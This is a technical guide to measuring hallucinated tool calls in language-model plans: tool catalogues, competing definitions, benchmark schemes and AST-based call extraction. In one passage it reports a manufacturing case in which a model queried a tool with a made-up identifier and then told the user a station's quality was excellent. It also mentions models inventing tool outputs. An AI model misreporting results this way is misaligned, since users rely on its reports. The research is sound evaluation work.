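# Measuring hallucinated tool calls in plans written by language models

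## Plans, tool catalogues and calls to functions that do not exist

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing which fragments are likely to come next and picking one. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own, so developers list some functions in the prompt (the text the model receives) and run the calls that the model writes in reply. Sometimes the model writes a call to a function that the developers did not supply. Engineers call this a hallucinated tool call, although studies disagree about which other mistakes the term covers.

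OpenAI introduced the practice as "function calling" in June 2023, and Anthropic prefers the term "tool use". *Tool calling* (Rijo, 2026) treats both terms as synonyms for "tool calling". In this usage, a tool is a function that the model may request.

### How a model receives functions and writes a call

A tool definition has a name, a plain-language description, and a schema. The schema is machine-readable and lists the function's parameters, their types, and which ones a call must include. Developers usually write it in JSON, a text format for lists and labelled fields.

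Take an office assistant with six functions, where `crm` stands for the firm's database of customers:

```
files.search(query)
files.read(id)
crm.get_contact(company)
calendar.find_slot(week)
calendar.create_event(time, guests)
mail.send(to, subject, body)
```

The full definition of the fifth might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "calendar.create_event",
  "description": "Create a calendar event and invite the guests.",
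  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "time":   {"type": "string"},
      "guests": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
    },
    "required": ["time", "guests"]
  }
}
```

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) formally defines a tool as a name $n$, documentation $d$, an optional dictionary of parameters $p$, and an executable function $e$. A call is a pair $\langle n, \mathit{args} \rangle$ whose arguments must conform to $p$. The model receives only text about the function. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's servers insert the definitions into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of the prompt) in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template: a sentence saying that tools are available, formatting rules, the definitions, and then any instructions the developer has added.

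Small changes to the wording of a tool's definition can greatly affect how often models pick it. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models chose between two email tools that differed in the name of one parameter. When one tool called the parameter `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models picked that tool in only 1 to 10% of trials. When the name was `receiver`, they picked it in 35 to 51% of trials, where 50% would be an even split. The schema therefore helps determine which tool a model picks, as well as how it fills in the arguments.

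To use a tool, the model generates a short structured block in place of ordinary prose:

```json
{"name": "crm.get_contact", "arguments": {"company": "Acme"}}
```

A tool call is only text when the model writes it. The application around the model has to read the call, find a function with the name given, run it, and send the output back as text. The model then either answers the user or writes another call. The part of the application that looks up the function by name is the dispatcher.

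### The catalogue and the visible menu

The tool catalogue is the fixed, versioned list of functions that a plan may call, with their names and parameters. The office assistant's catalogue has six entries and fits easily into a prompt, but larger ones do not. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes five connected services whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before the user has typed anything. Anthropic's solution is a search tool that fetches three to five relevant definitions when the model needs them. OpenAI offers a similar tool and suggests, as a rough guide, showing fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

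The visible menu is the part of the catalogue that the model receives for a given task. A function can be in the catalogue but missing from the menu, which affects what we can fairly blame on the model. *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a case where a user asked for a workflow that needed the step `send_slack_message`. The search component failed to suggest that step, and the model used the more general `send_notification`. The user got a worse workflow, but the model had never received the name of the right step.

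The person measuring has to fix and version the tool catalogue. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard through which servers offer functions to models, allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to vary with the requester's permissions. A function that existed when the model wrote the plan may be gone when the plan is checked, so the checker needs a snapshot of the list from when the plan was written.

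### Acting one step at a time, or planning ahead

Many agents (systems in which a model pursues a task through repeated calls) work reactively. In the notation of *As Expected?* (2026), a reactive executor computes $a_t = \pi(q, o_t, c_t)$, where $q$ is the task, $o_t$ is the latest observation, $c_t$ is a summary of the history, and $a_t$ is the one action that the policy $\pi$ produces next. If a file search returns nothing, the model can try another query. If the model calls a function that does not exist, the error message is also an observation, and the model can react to it.

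The alternative is to have the model write every step first, then have a simpler program execute the steps in order and return to the model only if something breaks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for well-defined tasks with a known set of tools, because planning once costs less than reasoning again at every step, but warns that an early failure can invalidate the rest of the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) notes that reactive agents lack a view of the whole task and can get stuck repeating the same failed action. Planning ahead also helps with oversight. In *Osprey* (2025), a framework for controlling accelerators, operators can inspect the complete plan and edit or reject individual steps before any tool runs.

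A finished plan is convenient to measure because it is a document whose calls anyone can list without executing them or working out how an earlier error changed the later steps. The drawback is that the model has to write step four before it has the result of step three.

### The Acme plan in three notations

Suppose a user asks the office assistant to find the Acme contract, book a meeting with Acme's contact, and email them. The model has the six definitions in its prompt and writes:

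```
files.search("Acme contract")
files.search("Acme contact person")
calendar.find_slot("next")
calendar.schedule_meeting(...)
mail.send(to, subject, body, attachment)
```

The plan reads well and its steps are in a sensible order, so someone without the tool catalogue would probably approve it. How many of its five calls count as hallucinated depends on the definition used.

Plans like this usually take one of three forms. The plainest is a JSON list with one entry per call:

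```json
[
  {"name": "files.search", "arguments": {"query": "Acme contract"}},
  {"name": "files.search", "arguments": {"query": "Acme contact person"}},
  {"name": "calendar.find_slot", "arguments": {"week": "next"}}
]
```

and so on for the remaining two. Industrial versions get more complicated, because the entries can contain loops and conditions with further entries inside them. Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, tested six models on IBM's workflow product, where a plan is a JSON document assembled from ready-made action blocks. When a model had to write the whole document in one go, between 31.5 and 82.8% of the results were structurally valid, depending on the model. Having it write the variables first, then the top-level blocks, then the nested ones raised the range to 74.1–97.8%. Those figures take in syntax, parameter types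 and wiring as well as references to real blocks, so one cannot subtract them from 100 and call the remainder a hallucination rate.

A second form is a program in a domain-specific language, a small language that somebody designed for one kind of job. Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024), in *Plan with Code*, worked with a Microsoft language for office automation that borrows its syntax from JavaScript and treats each available service as a function, with names such as `shared_outlook.SendEmailV2`. The language of He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, divides a plan into named states. Each state offers one or more transitions, and a transition performs at most one action before it jumps to the next state. Part of the Acme plan, in a simplified version of that style:

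```
state LOOKUP:
    contract = call(files.search, "Acme contract")
    goto(FIND_TIME)

state FIND_TIME:
    slot = call(calendar.find_slot, "next")
    goto(BOOK)
```

The third form is ordinary code, usually Python, in which the approved functions are the only route to the outside world:

```python
hits = files.search("Acme contract")
if hits:
    slot = calendar.find_slot("next")
```

In rough outline, Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* has the model write a script, which runs in an isolated container and pauses at each tool call until the developer's application supplies the result. One script can check the expenses of 20 employees with 20 lookups in a loop, whereas a reactive agent would go back to the model 20 times. Code is also the least restrictive of the three notations, because Python has thousands of names of its own that are not in the tool catalogue.

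### Why a model writes a name that is not on the list

A model generates a function name the same way it generates a sentence, one token at a time, based on which tokens are likely. Putting `calendar.create_event` in the prompt makes that name much more likely but does not, by itself, rule out other names. Training data contain a lot of calendar software, so a model that has just written `calendar.` in a task about booking a meeting may well continue with `schedule_meeting`, even if the prompt lists no such function.

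Removing the tool list from the prompt shows the habit directly. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes such a test on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The experimenters fed it 651 passages of reasoning with no tool definitions, and it still tried to call tools: `container.exec` in 4.8% of cases, `repo_browser.print_tree` in 3.4%, and `repo_browser.apply_patch` in 1.2%. They interpret these as real tools left over from training. But when they asked the model to list the functions beginning with `repo_browser`, it produced more than 170 names, most of them rarely. These look like inventions that follow a familiar pattern. An off-list name may therefore be a real function remembered from elsewhere or one that never existed. Because the prompt contained no list, this test does not show whether the habit also overrides a list that is present.

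*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) makes use of the same tendency. The method gives a model the description of a tool, asks it many times for a name, and picks the candidate that resembles the most others. The developer then gives the tool that name. If a model kept proposing `schedule_meeting` for the fifth function of the office assistant, the developer would rename the function in the catalogue without changing the model.

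That option is not open to everyone. Company-specific names are often odd, and the functions behind them may be newer than the model. Bassamzadeh and Methani attribute the frequent hallucinations in their setting to custom names, the large number of services and the services' constant turnover. Developers can also add an instruction, as in the prompt reproduced in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which forbids any tool "not explicitly provided". Such an instruction changes the probability of a hallucinated call but does not rule one out.

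### What happens when the plan runs

A strict dispatcher stops when it cannot find the function a model has called. The sample code in OpenAI's guide raises "Unknown function", and the engine in *ToolRLA* (2026) returns an error with a list of the valid names. The Model Context Protocol's specification and its Python library treat the error differently. The specification classes an unknown tool as a protocol error, a type its maintainers think models are less likely to be able to fix, and makes showing it to the model optional. According to Model Context Protocol's *Troubleshooting*, the Python library passes the message to the model as a result marked as an error, because the model made the call and should have the chance to try again.

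*StateMirror* (2026) covers 9,595 hallucinated calls by coding agents. The agents used a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens before making a retry that fit the facts, and in 30.3% of episodes no retry ever came. More than 85% of the calls rested on false assumptions about files or Python names, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effort of recovering from a call to an unknown tool.

When a model writes a plan in advance, the damage from a hallucinated call depends on which steps have already run. A strict dispatcher would stop the Acme plan at `calendar.schedule_meeting`, after two searches and a calendar lookup, none of which do any harm. If the model had put the email first, Acme's contact would have received an invitation to a meeting that isn't on anyone's calendar.

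A loose dispatcher is arguably worse. If it runs the function with the most similar name, it might replace `schedule_meeting` with `create_event`, which is probably what the user wanted, or with `find_slot`, which is not, and the log would show no error either way. Duplicate names can have a similar effect. When a developer registers two functions under one name in the protocol's Python library, the library keeps the first and drops the second with a single warning in the server log, so a plan written for the second function runs the first instead.

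### Why a machine can check this

A function name in a plan is much easier to check than a claim in prose. If the assistant had written that Acme signed its contract in March, a checker would have to find the contract, read it, and decide whether "signed" covers an exchange of emails. For a plan, the checker tests whether $n \in N$ for each call $\langle n, \mathit{args} \rangle$, where $N$ is the set of names in the catalogue. This list is finite, complete, and written before the model started. It is also authoritative, so `calendar.schedule_meeting` does not exist for this plan even if other products have it. Two people who check the same plan against the same snapshot get the same answer, and neither needs a second model to act as judge.

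Working systems already check that the names in a plan exist before executing it. A component of the IBM product verifies that every action block in a workflow exists. In *SPIN* (2026), a plan assigns each task to a named agent, and the validator rejects plans that name an agent outside the allowed list. A method by He and colleagues checks more than names. It proves before anything runs that, for example, a plan never cancels an airline booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. The proof requires someone to turn the airline's policy into formal rules and check them by hand.

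Wrenn and colleagues point out that a workflow can pass every structural check and still use the wrong blocks, so they use a separate language model to judge whether the blocks suit their purpose. The second line of the Acme plan, for example, looks for a contact person by searching the files. It passes a check against the catalogue because `files.search` is listed and takes a query, even though the catalogue also contains `crm.get_contact`.

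## Deciding what counts as a hallucinated call

The call to `calendar.schedule_meeting` is the only one in the Acme plan that everyone who uses the term "hallucinated call" would count. Some researchers would also count the file search for Acme's contact person and the call that passes an `attachment` to `mail.send`, which has no such parameter. Others would add repeated calls, badly timed calls, and calls that rest on a false assumption about the outside world.

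### Five definitions, from narrow to wide

The narrowest definition covers only out-of-catalogue calls, whose function name is not in the tool catalogue. The checker needs only the list of names, so the result depends on judgment only in deciding what the list contains. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, used a definition like this to test models on calls to machine-learning libraries. They counted a call as hallucinated if it matched nothing in their database ("invoking an entirely imagined tool") and as an "error" if it misused something real. They still had to decide what counted as a name, because many of their calls go through one function, `torch.hub.load`, and specify the network to load in the arguments. They treated those arguments as part of the tool's identity. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a planning benchmark for agents that act in a physical setting, also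 limits hallucination to names outside a fixed vocabulary, but its vocabulary includes objects as well as actions.

The next definition adds invented parameters, which are argument names that the called function does not define. The checker needs the schema of each function to find them, and two checkers with the same schema should agree. An omitted required argument fails the same schema check, but the model has invented nothing. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) puts both faults in one class, "invalid usage", so a count of that class is larger than a count of invented parameters.

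Wrong-tool calls are harder to identify because the function exists and the arguments fit its schema, but the tool is a poor choice for the step. Detecting them requires a reference answer or a judge. Reference answers are repeatable but can be too strict. For example, Patil and colleagues point out that more than 40 models could serve for a request to classify an image. A judge, whether a person or another language model, can accept alternatives, but two judges may disagree. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a tool that is known to be wrong. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) describes altering a copy of the right tool in a single respect and adding it to the available tools. If the model picks a "research-grade" converter for an ordinary unit conversion, the experimenter knows that it chose the tool because of an exaggerated claim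 of capability. This method works for prepared test tasks but not for plans from daily use.

To catch repeated or badly timed calls, the checker has to look at the whole sequence. Exact repeats are easy to find, but repetition is sometimes sensible, as when a plan checks the calendar again after changing it. Bad timing can also be checked objectively if someone has written down what each action requires. Otherwise, a judge has to assess it. *Embodied Agent Interface* has such written requirements. If a plan puts down a book that the agent has never grasped, the checker reports a missing step, and if the agent grasped it earlier but no longer holds it, the checker reports a wrong order. The benchmark counts both errors separately from hallucination.

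The widest of the five definitions covers any call whose preconditions are false, so the checker needs access to the live environment. *StateMirror* uses this definition for coding agents, and only 12.7% of the calls it counts as hallucinated have schema faults. Whether a file exists can change between steps. If a plan creates a file in step two and reads it in step three, a checker that examined the disk only before step one would wrongly flag the read.

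A broader definition than this requires judging faithfulness in general, rather than only checking calls. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts any action that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history, or what the agent can observe. It uses language models as judges, and on a sample of 160 cases, three such judges matched human labels between 75.6 and 76.9% of the time. That is a lot of disagreement for a measurement, and much of it comes from how broad the question is.

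### One plan, three rates

Here is the Acme plan again, with the objections marked:

```
files.search("Acme contract")
files.search("Acme contact person")        wrong tool
calendar.find_slot("next")
calendar.schedule_meeting(...)             not in the catalogue
mail.send(to, subject, body, attachment)   invented parameter
```

If only out-of-catalogue calls count, the plan has 1 hallucinated call out of 5, or 20%. Counting calls with invented parameters adds `mail.send`, for 2 of 5, or 40%. Counting wrong-tool calls as well adds the second file search, which should have been `crm.get_contact`, for 3 of 5, or 60%. All three rates come from the same plan and catalogue, but a reader who saw 20% in one paper and 60% in another might conclude that one model hallucinated calls three times as often as the other.

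The 60% is also easier to dispute. Someone could reasonably argue that searching the files made sense because the contract names Acme's contact person, but there is no comparable defence of `schedule_meeting`.

Counting other errors as hallucinated calls can change which of two models comes out ahead. Patil and colleagues reported invented calls and other errors separately. When the models received only the user's question, with no documentation, GPT-3.5 invented calls on 35.73% of the HuggingFace questions and made other errors on 47.46%. GPT-4's figures were 37.16% and 43.03%. GPT-3.5 does slightly better if only invented calls count, but GPT-4 does better if the two are combined, with a total of 80.19% against 83.19%. The check was looser on the HuggingFace questions, where a model only had to name the right domain. Both models are also long out of date, though combining the figures could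 change the ranking of newer models in the same way.

### The Reliability Alignment scheme

One of the most fully worked-out measurements uses a wide definition. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, divide hallucinations into errors of selection and errors of usage, with two subtypes each:

| Subtype | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Tool type (selection) | A tool that is unrelated to the task, or that does not exist |
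| Tool timing (selection) | The same call again, with identical inputs and outputs |
| Tool format (usage) | Invalid JSON, wrong parameter names, missing required parameters, values of the wrong type |
| Tool content (usage) | Parameter values that the model made up |

Fixed rules catch structural faults such as broken JSON and missing parameters. For the rest, Xu and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. It assesses relevance from the user's query and the tool's description, answering "Irrelevant", "Relevant" or "Unsure". It assesses content by checking whether the conversation supports each value. A user ID or a flight number has to appear in the conversation, while a search keyword only has to follow from it.

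For a task with $N_{\text{total}}$ calls, of which $N_{\text{hallucination}}$ are hallucinated, the rate is

$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{N_{\text{hallucination}}}{N_{\text{total}}} & \text{if } N_{\text{total}} > 0 \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the published figure is the average of $H$ over all tasks. A model that makes no calls scores a perfect zero. That is often the right result on their benchmark, RelyToolBench. Of its 958 tasks, 348 are solvable. In another 262 a language model has hidden information that the tools need, and in the remaining 348 the tools do not suit the task. On the solvable tasks, though, a model could lower its rate by doing nothing, so the rate needs a measure of success beside it.

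Xu and colleagues supply one, the Reliable Pass Rate:

$$\text{RePR} = \text{Pass Rate} - \text{Task Hallucination Rate}.$$

The second term is the share of tasks that the model passed with an answer that depends on a hallucinated call. A language model identifies these tasks by comparing each final answer with the results of the flagged calls. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had first trained on tool use, passed 82.6% of tasks but had a Reliable Pass Rate of 65.3%. So in about 17 of every 100 tasks, the model passed with an answer that depended on a hallucinated call.

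They then trained the model to switch tools or ask the user a question when it lacked what it needed. Its hallucination rate fell from 50.8% to 14.6%, and its Reliable Pass Rate rose to 77.2%. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 8.3%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 63.4%. These results call for some caution because GPT-4o was the judge and also sorted the examples for part of the training, so the trained model had learned from the verdicts of the judge that later scored it. GPT-4o also judged its own calls, which produced the 8.3% figure.

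To check the judge, human annotators reviewed 150 of its classifications, 50 from each of three groups. They agreed with 46 of the "no hallucination" verdicts, 45 of the invented-value verdicts and 48 of the irrelevant-tool verdicts, or 139 of 150 (92.7%) overall. The check did not cover timing errors. Even with this level of agreement, the judge could miss a large share of hallucinations when the reported rate is low. If 8% of all the calls it passes are hallucinated, as 4 of the 50 were here, a model with a reported rate of about 8% would have almost as many missed hallucinations as flagged ones. Four cases are too few to estimate that 8% precisely, but they are reason enough to be cautious about small differences between good models.

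The tool type category is the bigger problem for anyone studying calls to functions that do not exist. It merges fabricated tools with real but irrelevant ones, so nobody can recover the out-of-catalogue rate from the published totals. Tool format likewise merges invented parameters with omitted ones and with broken JSON. Such merging is common. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also counts unavailable and incorrect tools in a single selection rate, although it reports invented argument names separately.

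The scheme would flag two calls in the Acme plan, `schedule_meeting` under tool type and `mail.send` under tool format. It would probably not flag the second file search, because the judge's instructions limit "Irrelevant" to tools with no bearing on the query, and the user did ask for a file. But a strict judge could flag `calendar.find_slot("next")` for a made-up value, because the user never said which week the meeting should be in. That would again give 3 of 5, or 60%, but the third flagged call would be different. Two studies that use wide definitions can therefore report the same rate while counting different calls as wrong.

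### ToolScan's seven error types

An earlier benchmark avoided a single hallucination rate altogether. Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolScan*, wrote 150 queries, had people annotate the acceptable ways of answering them, and scored models separately on seven types of error:

| Error type | What the model does | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect Function Name | Calls a function that is not on the list | The list |
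| Incorrect Argument Name | Invents a parameter | The schema |
| Incorrect Argument Type | Gives a value of the wrong type | The schema |
| Invalid Format Error | Writes a call in the wrong format | The format rules |
| Repeated API Calls | Makes exactly the same call again | The earlier calls |
| Incorrect Argument Value | Gives a wrong value or omits a required one | Reference solutions |
| Insufficient API Calls | Makes too few calls to finish the task | Reference solutions |

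In these definitions, Kokane and colleagues use the word "hallucinates" only for function names and argument names, which matches the 40% reading of the Acme plan. For the two types that need reference solutions, they compare the model's calls with every acceptable sequence and keep the comparison that gives the fewest errors. This reduces the problem of tasks having several right answers, provided the annotators thought of them all.

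Their score for a query is $1 - e/N$, where $e$ is the number of faulty calls and $N$ is the maximum number of steps the model may take. This is not a call-level rate, because $N$ is the step limit rather than the number of calls made. A model that makes two calls, one of them faulty, under a limit of ten steps scores 0.9, although half of its calls were wrong. Higher scores are better, unlike with most hallucination rates.

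The most common fault was leaving out needed calls, which a count of bad calls misses because the plan contains nothing to flag. GPT-4o scored 0.92 on function names but 0.59 on making enough calls. The Acme plan also omits a call, `crm.get_contact`, and a checker can detect this only indirectly, from the file search that took its place.

Later papers have altered these categories. *PALADIN* (2025), which trains agents to recover from failed tools, attributes error types to ToolScan that are not among its seven, such as "Tool Output Hallucination". In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) repeat the list correctly, but their own taxonomy merges hallucinated function names with another benchmark's counts of wrong numbers of calls. Comparing out-of-catalogue rates therefore requires the definitions in the original study.

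### The dispute over the word

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reserves the term "hallucination" for "code references which don't exist at all" and treats bugs and other mistakes separately (*Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, 2025). He argues that invented methods do little harm because the program fails as soon as someone runs it. The programmer can then fix the call or give the error back to the model, and some systems do this automatically. He worries instead about code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

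There is a good case for his usage, because an invented tool name can be checked against a list of available tools and needs a different remedy from a bad choice among real ones. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction on theoretical grounds in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They propose that a model hallucinates when its output implies something false about a stated reference world, as when an agent clicks a "Submit" button on a page that has none. If the agent understands the page correctly but chooses poorly, they call it a planning error.

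By this test, `schedule_meeting` and `attachment` are both hallucinations, since the first implies that a function exists and the second that `mail.send` can take a file. The search for the contact person looks more like poor planning, but it is hard to be sure because the plan does not show whether the model assumed that the catalogue had no contact function. The test supports a line at 40%, slightly wider than Willison's, and leaves the third call in doubt.

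Willison's claim about harm carries over to plans less well than his definition does. He has in mind a programmer who runs code to test it, but in a live plan, the steps before an invented call have already taken effect when that call fails. Running a plan also tests only the steps that run. Python looks up a function when execution reaches it, so an invented call inside an `if` block can go unnoticed for months until the condition is true. Willison says he has come to regret trusting rarely used branches he had not tried. Checking names before execution finds invented calls in such branches at once.

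Those who prefer a broad definition start from the harm to the user. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, include wrong tools, malformed parameters and "tool bypass", in which the model makes up a tool's output without calling it. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) puts non-existent and irrelevant tools in one class and incorrect, omitted and fabricated parameters in another. Both treat a hallucination as the model acting on something it had no grounds for, and a person who relies on the result has little reason to care whether the error was in a tool's name or a parameter's value.

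In a manufacturing case described in *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), developers gave a model twelve analytics tools that accepted any text as a parameter. When a user asked about faults at a bonding station, the model called a real tool with a made-up identifier. The query returned no rows, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifier values. The calls with fabricated identifiers would all pass checks against the tool catalogue and the schema, and they ran without error.

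Willison could accept all of this and still call it a mistake rather than a hallucination, since he warns about silent errors himself. Much of the dispute is therefore about words, but the definition matters when somebody publishes a rate. Readers may take a low rate under the narrow definition as evidence that a system is safe. If the definition is wide, a high rate may lead them to think that a model keeps inventing functions when it mostly makes debatable choices.

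*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term even more broadly. It studies what a model tells the user after a correct call, and one of its categories covers offers to do things for which no tool exists. If the office assistant ended with an offer to book a taxi, that sentence would fall into this category. Like tool bypass, this fault is in the text around the calls, so it does not belong in a rate whose denominator is the number of calls in a plan.

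### Reporting separate counts

The best practice is to publish a separate count for each kind of fault. A reader can add separate counts together but cannot take a merged figure apart. For the Acme plan the record might look like this:

```
calls in the plan                    5
out-of-catalogue calls               1   calendar.schedule_meeting
calls with an invented parameter     1   mail.send: attachment
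wrong-tool calls (human judgement)   1   files.search for the contact
exact repeats                        0
preconditions                        not checked
```

The record should say "not checked" where that applies, because a blank or a zero would suggest that somebody had checked. It should also name the method behind each line, since a count from a list and a count from a model judge have different margins of error. In a larger sample, one call can have two faults, such as an invented parameter on a tool that was the wrong choice. The lines may then add up to more than the number of faulty calls, so the study should report both.

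Liu and colleagues ask every evaluator to state the reference world, the part of it shown to the model, and the rule for settling conflicts between sources. For plans, these are the version of the catalogue, the menu shown to the model, and a rule that the catalogue overrides anything the model learned in training. If a study has room for only one headline figure, the out-of-catalogue count, labelled as such, is the safest choice because other people can reproduce it from the plans and the catalogue alone.

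## Preparing the catalogue and extracting the calls from a plan

Two people who count the out-of-catalogue calls in the same plans should get the same number. To do so, they need the same list of tool names and have to agree on which pieces of text in a plan are calls. They may differ on either, because tool names repeat across suppliers and a plan written as code can call a function under a different name from the one in the catalogue.

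### Freezing the catalogue

The tester should save the catalogue as a file before any model writes a plan, give it a version number, and put later changes into a new version. If the tools come from a server, one request may not fetch them all. The Model Context Protocol, for example, lets a server send its tool list in pages. A script that stops after the first page saves an incomplete catalogue, and the checker will flag correct calls to any tool on the later pages as hallucinated.

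An entry for the office assistant's fifth function might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "calendar.create_event",
  "shown_as": "calendar_create_event",
  "aliases": [],
  "deprecated": ["calendar.add_event"],
  "parameters": {"time": "string", "guests": "list of strings"},
  "required": ["time", "guests"],
  "extra_parameters": false,
  "returns": "string"
}
```

The catalogue needs the `shown_as` field because the model may see a different name from the one the server uses. The protocol allows tool names to contain dots and to be up to 128 characters long. Developers in a forum thread, *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, report that OpenAI's interface does not accept dots and rejected a 66-character name for exceeding a limit of 64. All six of the office assistant's tool names contain a dot, so under that rule a developer would have to show the model something like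 `calendar_create_event`. A checker that matched calls only against the dotted names would flag every call.

A tool's old name belongs in the catalogue only if the dispatcher still accepts it. Adobe's *Tool Naming Conventions* (2026) advises developers to avoid renaming tools and, where they must, to consider keeping the old name as a deprecated alias. While `calendar.add_event` still works as an alias, a call to it is outdated but not hallucinated. Once the developer removes the alias, the same call is out-of-catalogue, even if the function existed when the model learned its name.

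JSON Schema, the format that the protocol uses, allows an object to contain extra fields unless the schema sets `"additionalProperties": false`. Many definitions omit that setting, including the one for `calendar.create_event` in the office assistant's prompt, so an ordinary schema validator would accept a call with an invented `location`. The tester should compare argument names directly with the listed parameters, and use a field like `extra_parameters` to mark the few tools that accept arbitrary arguments.

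For plans in Python, the file also has to list the parts of the language that a plan may use, such as `len`, `print` and the `json` module. Otherwise every `len()` counts as a hallucinated call. Module names can clash with tool names. Python's standard library has a `calendar` module, so a plan that begins with `import calendar` may get that module instead of the office assistant's calendar tools, and then even `calendar.create_event` fails. The tester has to decide which of the two the name refers to and set up the environment to match. A plan may also call a real function that is on neither list. For example, `requests.get` fetches a web page and exists in a popular Python library, but a plan restricted to the catalogue may not use it. Such a call counts as out-of-catalogue, with a note that the model did not make up the function.

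### Tools that share a name

Every name in the catalogue must point to exactly one function. The protocol calls for unique names only within a single server, and developers often connect several. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports a survey of 1,470 servers from two public registries, made by starting each server and listing its tools. Of the 12,643 tools listed, 775 (about 6%) had name collisions. The most common colliding name was `search`, on 32 servers. `get_user` and `execute_query` appeared on 11 each, `send_message` on 9 and `search_files` on 8.

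No assistant is connected to all 1,470 servers, so the 6% collision rate does not apply to a typical catalogue. Still, an office assistant with a file service, a chat service and a customer database could easily have two tools called `search`. Looking up the name then succeeds for a call to either tool, but the name doesn't determine which schema the checker should apply. If it applies the wrong one, it can count a valid argument as an invented parameter.

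Easterbrook and Payne report in *Tool-space Interference* that model providers' interfaces reject a request that contains two tools with the same name, so client developers have each devised their own workaround, such as adding the server's name as a prefix. The catalogue should store the prefixed name exactly as the model saw it. The protocol's maintainers warn that the names servers give themselves may also repeat, so it is safer for the tester to assign the prefixes. Microsoft also lists names that differ only slightly, such as `web_search`, `websearch` and `search_web`. The catalogue should keep these as separate entries and leave the comparison step to determine whether a near-miss spelling counts as a match.

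About 15% of the surveyed servers (226) declare that their list of tools can change while the server is running. For those, the tester should save a fresh copy of the list with each batch of plans.

### Reading a plan as a tree

With the catalogue fixed, the checker has to find the calls. Searching the text for a word followed by an opening bracket works on simple plans and fails on many others. A more reliable way is to use the parser of the language in which the model wrote the plan. A parser turns text into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that represents each part of the program as a node and shows which parts belong to which. For the line `mail.send(to="ana@acme.example", body="Hello")`, the tree looks roughly like this:

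```
Call
  function:  Attribute "send" of Name "mail"
  keywords:  to   = "ana@acme.example"
             body = "Hello"
```

An example in the documentation of Python's *ast*, the module that builds these trees, shows the advantage. The line `f"sin({a}) is {sin(a):.3}"` builds a sentence around a computed number. It contains `sin(` twice, first as plain text, which the tree stores as a constant, and then as a call, which the tree stores as a Call node. According to the documentation, the structure of the tree can change with each Python release, so the tester should record the parser version along with the catalogue version.

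JSON plans are simpler because the checker just reads the `name` field of every entry, including entries inside loops and conditions. Plans in a small special-purpose language need that language's own parser, and sometimes an extra rule. For example, one step in the state-based notation for the Acme plan is `call(files.search, "Acme contract")`. Python's parser would treat this as a call to a function named `call`, but the tool is the first argument, `files.search`, so the checker needs a rule to take the tool's name from there.

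### The extraction, step by step

For a Python plan, the whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
code = the code block in the model's reply
tree = parse(code)        # on failure: record "unparsed plan" and stop

aliases   = imported names, and variables set directly to a function
helpers   = functions that the plan defines
variables = all other names that the plan assigns

for each Call node in tree:
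    name = dotted name of the function
    if there is no dotted name, or it begins with a variable:
        label "undecidable", go to next call
    if name uses an alias: replace the alias with the full name
    if name is a helper or an allowed built-in: go to next call
    if name is not in the catalogue:
        label "out-of-catalogue", go to next call
    label "in catalogue"
    for each argument:
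        if the schema has no place for it: label "invented parameter"
```

Models often surround code with explanation, and a parser stops at the first English sentence. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) found syntax errors in up to 15.6% of the code from the stronger models they tested. The largest source of these errors was code mixed with explanation. The tester should extract the code by a fixed rule and keep the raw reply. The tester can decide how to count unparsed plans in the denominator when calculating the rate.

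The checker needs two more rules for arguments. The first covers arguments passed by position, without parameter names, as in the Acme plan's `mail.send(to, subject, body, attachment)`. The function has three parameters but the call supplies four values, so the checker should count the extra one as an invented parameter. A checker that reads only named arguments would miss it. The second rule covers calls that pass a whole dictionary of arguments at once, which Python allows, as in `mail.send(**details)`. The tree then contains an argument with no name, and the checker should label that call's parameters undecidable.

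### Six cases that defeat a text search

The following script is short but contains most of the difficulties:

```python
from mail import send as notify

def label(company):
    return "Contract for " + company

# crm.lookup_person("Acme") no longer works
hits = files.search(label("Acme"))
hits[0].download()
notify(to="ana@acme.example", subject="Contract", body="See you soon")
if False:
    calendar.schedule_meeting("Tuesday")
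action = "create" + "_event"
getattr(calendar, action)(time="Tuesday", guests=["Ana"])
```

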